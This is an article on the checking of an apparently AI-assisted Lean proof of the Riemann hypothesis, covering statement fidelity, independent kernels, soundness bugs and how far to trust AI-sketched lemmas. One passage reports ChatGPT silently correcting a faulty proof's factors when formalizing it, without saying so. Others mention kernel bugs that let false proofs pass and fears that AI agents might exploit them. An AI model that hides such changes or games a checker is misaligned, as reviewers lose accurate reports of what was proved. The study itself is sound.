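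Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that a prose version drafted with Claude exceeded 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. The argument adapts Stepanov's method, which proves the analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields using polynomials that vanish many times at the same point. Repeated vanishing has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers, so Claude's main idea was to imitate it with long chains of theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

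*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hard part is proving an upper limit on certain sums over primes that holds throughout ranges arbitrarily far out. A zero with real part above ½ would push the sums over this limit somewhere in such a range, so no such zero exists. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part ½, so none can have real part below ½ either.

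### The statement

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted on Xena four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. The two communities explain on the Lean community blog that they used these questions as criteria. The first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by it.

Alpöge used Mathlib's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. This version excludes s = 1 as well as the trivial zeros. The zeta function is undefined at s = 1, but a function in Lean must have a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns a value to ζ(1).

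Such conventions make it easy to write a wrong definition. Mathlib assigns the sum 0 to any series that does not converge. If someone defined ζ only by its series, every s with real part at most 1 would count as a zero, and the "Riemann hypothesis" would be false. A mistake of this kind does little harm, because nobody can prove the resulting statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For example, if a faulty definition gave ζ no zeros, the hypothesis would be trivially true.

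Other theorems need far more definitions. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest ones. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition had dropped a group from the list, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected any proof. But this reasoning does not rule out a list that is too long, which would make the theorem true but weaker than intended.

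Sometimes the Lean code doesn't include the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among the 290 results in OpenAI's October collection that came with Lean code. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the paper.

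### Compiling the library

The second criterion is that the code compiles, meaning Lean can process every file without an error. This can be hard to test when a proof is very large. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

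*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a log of the checks published by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, reports that all 175,187 modules, or files of code, compiled without errors on the day of the release. Within a day, dozens of other people had also compiled the library, and all obtained the same exported proof. It is therefore very unlikely that the proof compiled only because of a fault in one person's computer or because someone doctored the result.

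Lean code also compiles if it has a "sorry" in place of a proof or declares a new axiom. But Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and a missing proof appears in that list as an extra axiom. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms: the axiom of choice, a rule that treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, and a rule for constructing new types in which equivalent objects become equal.

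### Matching the proof to the statement

A valid proof in a library can prove something other than what its statement appears to say. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for an author to redefine the natural numbers, or the operations on them, and then prove a statement that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In a library of 175,187 files, nobody could rule this out by reading them all.

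Volunteers therefore wrote a separate "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib. It contains the Riemann hypothesis and four related theorems, each with "sorry" in place of a proof. Two independently written programs, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, compared these statements and the definitions behind them with the theorems in Alpöge's library, and both found that they matched. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. To find out what Alpöge proved, a reader can thus read the challenge file and Mathlib's definitions and ignore the other 17 million lines.

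### Independent checkers

The last criterion is that the proof is valid, which Lean's kernel determines by checking every step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to deceive, and recommends stricter checks for that category. Compiling a library runs its author's code, which could interfere with the kernel. The volunteers therefore exported the proof to a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains only the logical steps and cannot run code. Several programs then checked the exported proof.

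| Checker | Written in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | C++ | Accepted all 175,187 modules |
| nanoda | Rust | Accepted the export in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | Lean | Accepted the export in just over 3 minutes |
| con-ron | Rust | Accepted the export |
| lean4lean | Lean | Accepted all modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps |

Older versions of con-leche and con-ron could not process the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. They had found no invalid step, so this was not a rejection. The official kernel had already accepted each module, but its separate run on the exported file was still unfinished on 22 November.

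On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems, about 76,000 lines long. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. The rewritten proof follows the original argument, so it is not independent evidence that the method works. But if the original 17-million-line proof had relied on a fault in a checker, the rewritten one would have had to rely on the same fault in less than 1/200 of the length.

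### Bugs in proof checkers

Lean users had good reason to worry about such faults in the summer of 2026. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get any statement accepted, even a false one.

Three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and an outdated version of nanoda accepted it.

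*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs. When one type was defined inside another, Lean's kernel failed to check certain unused parameters. The old version of nanoda did check them, but it overlooked a wrong type name elsewhere. The false proof put an invalid expression where the kernel did not check and wrote it in a form that nanoda accepted. The Lean developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving the bug report.

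A second checker gives the most protection when its errors are independent of the first one's. The Collatz case shows two ways this independence can fail. The official kernel and lean4lean shared a bug because lean4lean had copied that part of the kernel's design. Someone searching for a false proof can also look for one that exploits flaws in both checkers.

Lawrence Paulson wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. This is evidence that a second checker can help, but because the researcher was looking for mistakes, it is not evidence that one has ever stopped a false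 proof in ordinary use.

The programs around a kernel can have bugs too. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) uses a fault in how Lean handles text to make version 4.33.1 mark a short, meaningless proof as correct. Sutherland compiled the Riemann library with the same version, which is another reason not to rely on Lean's own check alone.

Some people feared that an AI system told to prove a hard theorem would exploit a bug instead. Breitner wrote in December that he had not yet seen an AI agent do this unless someone had asked it to.

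### Checkers that are proved sound

The developers' long-term answer was to prove that a checker cannot accept a false theorem. Under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a proof of its soundness. The proof interprets each Lean type as a set and each object of that type as a member of the set. Lean treats a statement as a type whose members are its proofs, so a false statement corresponds to the empty set. If con-leche accepted a proof of a false statement, the empty set would have a member, which is impossible.

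This guarantee depends on the consistency of the set theory used in the soundness proof, as de Moura (2026) points out in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The guarantee also depends on Lean's official kernel, which checked the soundness proof, because a bug in that kernel could in principle have let through a mistake about con-leche.

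Even a correct checker can give a wrong verdict if the compiler that turns it into a runnable program has a bug. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and then proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to have the same bug.

Several kernels, two of them proved sound, are very unlikely to have all accepted a false proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero.

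### Theorems with a different scope

A formal statement can be correct and still differ in scope from the theorem people associate with it. Alpöge proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians often use that name for a claim about much larger families of L-functions.

In a more technical example, OpenAI's formal statement about the matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4 covers only programs that add, subtract and multiply, while the main theorem in its paper also allows division. Leaving out division makes a lower bound weaker, because a program that divides might be faster than any that doesn't.

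In this case the difference does not affect the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 how to remove divisions. His method first shifts the inputs to values at which no denominator is 0, which is always possible if the number system is infinite. It then replaces each division with the first few terms of a series such as 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of products of two inputs, so terms of degree higher than 2 can be dropped, and the work grows only by a constant factor.

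Maier notes that the formal proof does not cover the paper's exact lower bound for each size of matrix. Readers who need that bound still have to rely on the prose proof, though the Lean proof is enough for those who need only the exponent. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean proof was rebuilt separately on 5 December and that two kernels accepted it.

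### Prose proofs that differ from the formal ones

Even when the statements match, a formal proof need not follow the prose proof that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT replaced the factors with the correct ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the original argument was sound.

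They found similar differences in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper bounds a solution's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the function it comes from. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 because it bounds an infinite sum differently. Another estimate, on the effect of pressure, has a different form and a different proof in Lean.

These differences do not weaken the final theorem, because Lean accepted every step leading to it. They do matter to anyone who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere, because Lean has not checked that lemma. Bastounis and colleagues say only that the prose proof needs the same refereeing as any other paper, not that it is wrong.

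Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that this task is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. That result concerns all possible texts, so it does not prevent a specialist from comparing one lemma with its Lean version, as the team did.

### Tymoczko's argument

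In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer proof of the four colour theorem had changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. Mathematicians can survey a traditional proof, meaning they can go through all of it and see that each step follows. Nobody could do this for the computer's part of Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof. People who believed the theorem relied on evidence that a program and a machine had worked properly. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem was known partly by experiment, so mathematicians had to either deny that it was proved or change their idea of proof.

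Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof, so a computer only adds a new way of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker answered the same year that ordinary proofs rest on experience too. A mathematician who does a long calculation by hand has only past experience to support the belief that nobody made a mistake. In 1998 Tyler Burge argued that knowledge gained through a computer can still be a priori, that is, not justified by experience. He compared relying on a computer to relying on one's own memory or on another person's word.

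The proof of the Riemann hypothesis fits Tymoczko's description better than the proof of the four colour theorem did, because people had not surveyed any substantial part of it. The volunteers also behaved like experimenters, repeating the same test on different machines, varying the software and looking for ways the result could be an artefact. Detlefsen and Luker's reply still seems right, because a referee's judgement of a 200-page paper is also fallible evidence, and usually weaker than a computer check. Tymoczko was right that knowledge from such a proof depends on physical evidence, but this doesn't make it less secure than knowledge from an ordinary proof.

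Formal proof has also improved the quality of this evidence. Appel and Haken's programs were used for only one theorem, so results on other theorems could not confirm that they worked. Lean's kernel has checked hundreds of thousands of theorems. If it checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for people to read, they could still read the statement of the hypothesis and the checker's rules.

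### Knowing that and knowing why

Weatherall and Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof's epistemic value, by which they mean its ability to do what mathematicians need proofs to do. In their view, people design formal systems to capture arguments that mathematicians already find convincing, so the formal proof is generally not what justifies belief in a theorem.

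The Riemann hypothesis is a clear exception to the last point. Mathematicians had strong evidence for it before November 2026, but the formal proof is their only reason to regard it as a theorem. The proof also lacks what the philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls transferability, because an expert cannot become convinced of the result just by considering each step.

Weatherall and Wolfson's claim about value is more convincing. They write that producing correct proofs is not in itself a contribution to mathematics, and cite a 1999 thought experiment by Yehuda Rav. Rav imagined an oracle that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. He thought it would ruin the subject, because mathematicians develop new concepts and methods while looking for proofs.

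A Lean proof gives people more to work with than such an oracle would, because they can study its steps. Two days after the release, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with several AI systems, that explains the argument for the zeta function. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms but doesn't prove any of them outright. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao ranked this proof last among three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November for how well people had "digested" them.

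That same day, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo's draft gave mathematicians much less reason to believe the theorem than Alpöge's code did, though it was far easier to read.

For many purposes, it is enough to know that the hypothesis is true. Thousands of published results assume it, and those that need only the Riemann hypothesis or its version for Dirichlet L-functions no longer depend on an unproved assumption. Volunteers have already combined Alpöge's proof with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on the sum of a number's divisors. But to extend the method to other L-functions, number theorists need to know which steps depend on special properties of Dirichlet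 L-functions, and they cannot learn this from the kernel checks.

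## Rules for using claims that are not fully proved

Mathematicians can safely use the unproved Riemann hypothesis by stating it as an assumption in their theorems. No comparable custom exists for a lemma that an AI system has sketched and nobody has checked. But mathematicians already argued about how to treat unproved claims in the 1990s, first over work inspired by physics and then over results that computers could make almost certain.

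### Should speculation carry a label?

In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn proposed a division of labour between predicting mathematical results and proving them. Physicists were making striking mathematical predictions without proofs, and Jaffe and Quinn wanted to welcome this work as "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics. Authors would have to label it by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". Whoever later supplied the proof would get a large share of the credit.

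They worried mainly about incentives. If someone takes full credit for a result without a complete proof, others gain little by writing one, and they cannot safely build on the result in the meantime. One of their examples was William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a large class of three-dimensional spaces, whose proof Thurston had never published in full. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes a smaller case. After leaving academia, Bessis announced a theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, never wrote down the proof, and later concluded that the announcement had removed any reason for someone else to do it.

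Thurston replied in 1994 that Jaffe and Quinn had misunderstood what mathematicians produce. Collas (2026) quotes him as saying, "What we are producing is human understanding." Early in his career, Thurston had proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians began to leave the subject. With geometrization, he put more effort into lectures and notes so that others could learn to think about the subject as he did. If mathematicians produce understanding, it makes little sense to divide them into those who speculate and those who prove, because both add to it.

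Michael Atiyah agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but he found the proposal too authoritarian. New subjects tend to start out disorderly, and he feared strict rules would stifle them. According to Klowden and Tao, most mathematicians also reacted negatively.

Thurston's defence works best when the person who makes a claim can explain it, and people who submit AI-written proofs often can't. Tao reports that dozens of these proofs have been submitted to the Erdős problems website. Many are probably correct, but in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for the proof, and several submitters have said they are not qualified to check it themselves. Readers then have nobody to ask about a missing step, so Jaffe and Quinn's case for labels is stronger now than it was in 1993.

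### Theorems with a price

In 1993, Doron Zeilberger predicted that mathematicians would one day stop insisting on proof because it would cost too much. He imagined a future paper announcing that Goldbach's conjecture was true with probability above 0.99999 and that complete certainty would cost $10 billion.

Zeilberger had in mind the algebraic identities he studied. He and Herbert Wilf had developed algorithms that reduce many such identities to a finite calculation, which can be too large to carry out in full. Testing an identity at randomly chosen numbers takes far less computation and can leave very little doubt that the identity is true.

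George Andrews objected in 1994 that Zeilberger had no evidence for the future he predicted. Andrews asked for an identity that a computer had discovered, that mattered outside the study of identities, and that was too complicated for Zeilberger's algorithm to prove. Without such an example, Andrews argued, mathematicians had no reason to give up the insight that proofs provide.

Zeilberger's price also makes sense only if some method is sure to succeed if paid for. Such a method exists for his identities but not for Goldbach's conjecture, where money can pay for an attempt but can't guarantee a proof. At $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved only two problems in the *FrontierMath Erdős* test.

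The cost of certainty has also fallen, contrary to what Zeilberger expected, as Anthropic's 11-day formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows.

### Why near-certainty does not count as proof

Testing whether a large number is prime is the standard example of getting a nearly certain result without a proof. For an odd number n, the Miller–Rabin test halves n − 1 until the result is odd. For n = 25, this gives 24, 12, 6 and 3. The tester picks a random base a below n and computes the remainders of a³, a⁶ and a¹² on division by 25. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders is n − 1. Any other outcome proves that n is not prime.

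With base 2, the remainders are 8, 14 and 21, so 25 is composite. With base 7, the first two remainders are 18 and 24, so 25 passes the test. Only four of the 24 possible bases (1, 7, 18 and 24) give this false result. Michael Rabin proved in 1980 that for any odd composite number, at most a quarter of the bases do so. Such a number therefore passes k rounds, each with a new random base, with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. For 50 rounds, this is less than one in 10³⁰.

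The Miller–Rabin bound of 4⁻ᵏ applies to the probability that a composite number passes k rounds, which differs from the probability that a number that has passed is composite. Only about one in 1,150 odd numbers with 1,000 digits is prime, so a randomly chosen one that passes ten rounds could have up to about a 0.1% chance of being composite, even though a composite number has at most about a one-in-a-million chance (4⁻¹⁰) of passing. After 50 rounds, both probabilities are too small for the difference to matter.

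In 1997 the philosopher Don Fallis asked why mathematicians refuse to accept a result as established when it rests on 50 runs of a probabilistic test. Certainty cannot be the reason, because a long proof by hand is much more likely to contain an error than the test is to fail in all 50 runs. Insight cannot be the reason either, because mathematicians accept long calculations that explain very little. Fallis concluded that, if the aim is to find out whether a statement is true, mathematicians have no principled reason to reject probabilistic proofs while accepting ordinary ones.

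Kenny Easwaran argued in 2009 that a published proof should convince any suitable expert who reads it, without the expert having to trust the author. A report that a number passed 50 rounds of the Miller–Rabin primality test fails this standard, because the error bound of 4⁻⁵⁰ depends on the author having chosen the bases at random. Some composite numbers pass the test for nearly a quarter of the bases. An author could try about 200 bases on such a number and report only the 50 that it passed. The reader could confirm all 50 calculations and still wrongly conclude that the number is prime.

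The reader could rerun the test with new bases, but would then be relying on a new experiment rather than the published argument. Jeffrey Jackson disputed this conclusion the same year, arguing that under any suitable definition, randomized arguments can convince a reader too.

Easwaran's answer correctly explains why journals do not print such results as theorems, but it gives no reason to doubt that the numbers are prime. Fallis is still right that we can reasonably believe they are. The distinction between believing a result and publishing it as a theorem is useful for AI-written mathematics, where a reader may reasonably believe a lemma long before anyone should publish it as proved.

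A proof sketch from an AI system is much weaker evidence than a primality test. A theorem guarantees the test's error bound of 4⁻ᵏ for every odd composite number, but no similar guarantee limits how often a model's sketches are wrong.

### Guidance for AI-written claims

Klowden and Tao expect AI systems to guess correct answers to very complex questions without anything resembling a proof, and they call for standard procedures for citing such guesses in the literature. They also describe how mathematicians learned to accept large computer proofs. Authors published code that others could run, put the computed parts into separate, clearly stated lemmas, and added data for simple consistency checks. An author could likewise state an unchecked AI result as a separate lemma and note which system supplied it and what anyone has verified.

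Such notes would have to stay with a claim each time it is cited. Tao helped start a project that used AI search tools to report what was already known about problems on an open-problem website. Klowden and Tao found that the tools treated those reports as authoritative in later searches, which made it harder to find anything new. If a paper cites an AI guess without a clear label, another system could later present the guess as established.

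The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, is the broadest set of recommendations so far. It asks authors to disclose their tools, supply formal proofs where feasible, and accept sole responsibility for correctness. It suggests that mathematical organizations could require a human description of the central arguments, formal verification "when appropriate", cross-checks between theory and computation, or outside review before submission. It does not specify when formal verification is appropriate or how to cite a claim that has passed only some of these checks.

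Disclosure can also be too vague to help. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) recount that a journal asked one of them in late September 2026 for an opinion on a paper. The paper carried a note that AI had helped to prepare it. The note could have meant that the author had developed the ideas with some assistance, or that a model had written everything. A referee needs to know which arguments came from a model and who has checked them.

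The Erdős problem website gives guidance on increasing confidence in an AI-generated proof. In a February 2026 post, Tao recommends this guidance for other problems too, and singles out formal proofs in Lean as potentially very strong evidence. But if an AI system also wrote the Lean code and no Lean expert supervised it, the result may be worthless, because the code may add axioms or misstate the theorem. The checks on the Riemann hypothesis proof addressed both risks.

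Some mathematicians want formal verification to be required. Members of the Lean community (2025) debated such a proposal for AI-written proofs on their forum. One objection was that it sets a double standard, since people's proofs also contain errors and journals rarely ask for formal versions of them.

There is a good reason to treat the two differently for now. Tao told Live Science in *Proof by intimidation* that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, which warned readers, and that AI has removed that warning. The extra demand should therefore depend on how reliable a system has proved to be, and should be relaxed if the evidence improves. *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world* (Tao, 2026) describes a report in which the UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences lists independent verification among its priorities.

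Tao's rule is stricter in another way. In "Mathematics in the Age of AI", he argues that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain is incomplete even if it has been formally verified. By this rule, Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was incomplete on the day the Lean community certified it, but number theorists could cite the hypothesis as a theorem from that day on. Tao's rule is about when authors have finished their work, not when others may rely on the result.

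### The case for less reliance on AI

In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Tao's blog, Cohn (2026) doubts that a proof contributes much if people cannot absorb it. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean shortcuts that save work now but create more later. Cohn writes that AI solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, even when correct and containing new ideas. Working through one can be slow and unpleasant, and mathematicians get less credit for this than for solving a problem.

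Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture. Other mathematicians have not been able to understand it fully, so even if it is valid, it has had little of the influence that a proof of this conjecture should have.

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed in September 2026 by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The signatories warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers could destroy "fertile ground" for new ideas. They also criticize companies for announcing solutions before anyone has written them up properly or credited earlier work.

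Sahai (2026), in *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, is more enthusiastic about the ideas AI systems produce, but expects every mathematician to learn what it feels like to be unable to keep up. If Sahai is right, mathematicians will face growing pressure to use results they do not understand.

Weinreich (2026) argues in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* for avoiding AI in mathematics altogether. Weinreich thinks people come to understand an argument by writing it, so reading and explaining machine-made proofs is a poor substitute. The paper compares mathematicians who pass on AI-written explanations of AI-written proofs to a chess novice who plays two grandmasters by secretly relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice can beat one of them this way, but nobody would credit the novice with the win.

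Weinreich wants departments to reserve some posts for mathematicians who do not use AI, and to give AI-free papers more weight in promotions. If AI-written papers become normal, journals could also certify "co-owners", meaning anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as its author is now expected to.

Most of these objections would apply even if every AI-written proof were correct, so better checking would not answer them. They are reasons to limit what mathematicians produce and reward, but they are little help in deciding how far to trust an unchecked lemma.

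### A worked example

Suppose an AI system gives a mathematician a 20-step proof sketch for a plausible lemma. The mathematician thinks each step has a 98% chance of being right and that the errors are independent. On those assumptions, the chance that the whole argument holds is 0.98²⁰, or only about 67%.

The lemma may be true even if the argument fails. If the mathematician would then give it a 70% chance on other grounds, the probability that it is true is 0.67 + 0.33 × 0.7 = 0.90.

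Next, the mathematician computes several hundred special cases, and the lemma holds in all of them. A true lemma was certain to pass, but suppose a false one had a 25% chance of passing, since the AI system may already have tried the easy cases. The Bayes factor is then 4, which raises the probability that the lemma is true to 97%.

A colleague who has seen the statement but not the sketch then reports a separate proof. Suppose the colleague had a 50% chance of finding a proof if the lemma is true, and a 5% chance of producing a faulty proof if it is false. The Bayes factor is 10, which raises the probability that the lemma is true to 99.7%.

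| Evidence so far | Lemma is true | Argument in the sketch holds |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch alone | 90% | 67% |
| Special cases hold | 97% | 72% |
| Colleague finds a separate proof | 99.7% | 74% |

Confidence in the original argument hardly changes, because neither check examined its steps. The mathematician now has good reason to believe the lemma but should not publish the sketch as its proof. The colleague's proof may be a better choice, once someone has checked it. Before the sketch could be used as a proof, someone would have to check its steps. If careful reading raised the reliability of each step from 98% to 99.8%, the whole argument would be 96% reliable.

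The second proof is much weaker evidence if it comes from a similar AI model. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, routinely asks two or three other models to find faults in a promising argument, but does not count their agreement as independent confirmation, because their errors are not independent. If a second model had a 40% chance of producing a faulty proof of a false lemma, instead of the colleague's 5%, the Bayes factor would fall from 10 to 1.25. The probability that the lemma is true would then be 98% instead of 99.7%, which makes the remaining risk about eight times as large.

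The probability that the whole argument holds also depends heavily on how reliable each step is. It is 82% if each step is 99% likely to be correct, but only 36% if each is 95% likely. Telling these rates apart takes a lot of checking, since 100 steps would contain about one error at 99% and five at 95%.

The chance that an argument holds also depends on whether errors in its steps tend to occur together. If each of 20 steps has a 98% chance of being correct, the whole argument could have a 98% chance of holding if one misunderstanding would spoil every step at once, or only 60% if no two errors ever occur together.

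In practice, the risk is rarely spread evenly across steps. An argument with nineteen routine steps, each 99.9% likely to be correct, and one hard step at 68% also has a 67% chance of being correct. Checking the hard step until it reaches 95% would raise that chance to 93%, while checking all the others perfectly would add about one percentage point. But finding the hard step is difficult. Tao observes that people's proofs usually show where the author struggled, for example through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and that AI-polished text can remove these signs.

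All these inputs should come from records of how similar claims turned out, but good records are scarce. AI solutions announced without the failed attempts are what Epoch AI calls "a numerator without a denominator". The mathematician can instead keep a private record by writing down a probability for each lemma before checking it. Idrissi argues for continuing independent audits because any such record can go out of date, since a system may perform differently after an update or on a new subject.

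### How much confidence each use needs

Whether 90% or 99.7% is enough depends on what happens if the lemma is false. Let b be the benefit of relying on a true lemma and c the cost of relying on a false one. Relying on it is worthwhile on average when its probability is greater than

c/(b + c)

This threshold is often low for choosing a research problem. If a true lemma would save a year of work and a false one would waste three months, a probability of 20% is enough. A lemma can be most worth studying when it is equally likely to be true or false, because either a proof or a counterexample would then be informative.

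A conditional theorem can be accepted without any confidence in its assumption. "If the lemma holds, then so does this result" is correct even if the lemma is false, although it may then be useless. Theorems that assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis are still valid after its refutation in 2026, but they no longer establish a minimum running time for any algorithm.

Gary Miller's original primality test, from 1976, used a fixed list of bases instead of random ones, and it was sure to be correct only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis held. The hypothesis is still unproved. If it holds for Dirichlet L-functions, checking every base up to 2(log n)² settles whether n is prime. For a number with 1,000 digits, this means more than ten million bases, so the random version is more practical.

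Using a claim in further proofs requires much more confidence, because an error can spread to everything built on it, as with the linked papers in OpenAI's October release. Authors can limit the damage by stating an unchecked lemma as an assumption in each theorem that uses it. In Lean, they can declare the lemma as an axiom, and it will appear in the list of axioms for every theorem that depends on it. If the lemma turns out to be false, others can find all the affected results.

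In engineering, the consequences of an error vary enormously. Cook (2025), in *Automation and Validation*, contrasts a recommendation engine, where an occasional bad suggestion loses a few sales, with an aircraft collision avoidance system, where an error could be catastrophic. Engineers don't always need a proof. Encryption software routinely uses numbers that have passed randomized primality tests but haven't been proved prime, since after enough rounds a computer fault is more likely than a composite number passing every test.

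If a failure would do a million times as much harm as a success would do good, the threshold for using a lemma is 99.9999% confidence. The AI-sketched lemma in the example falls short of this, with about a three in a thousand chance of being false. Even that estimate depends on guesses about how often a false lemma passes each check. For an aircraft, engineers would need a fully checked proof of the lemma or a design that stays safe if the lemma is false.
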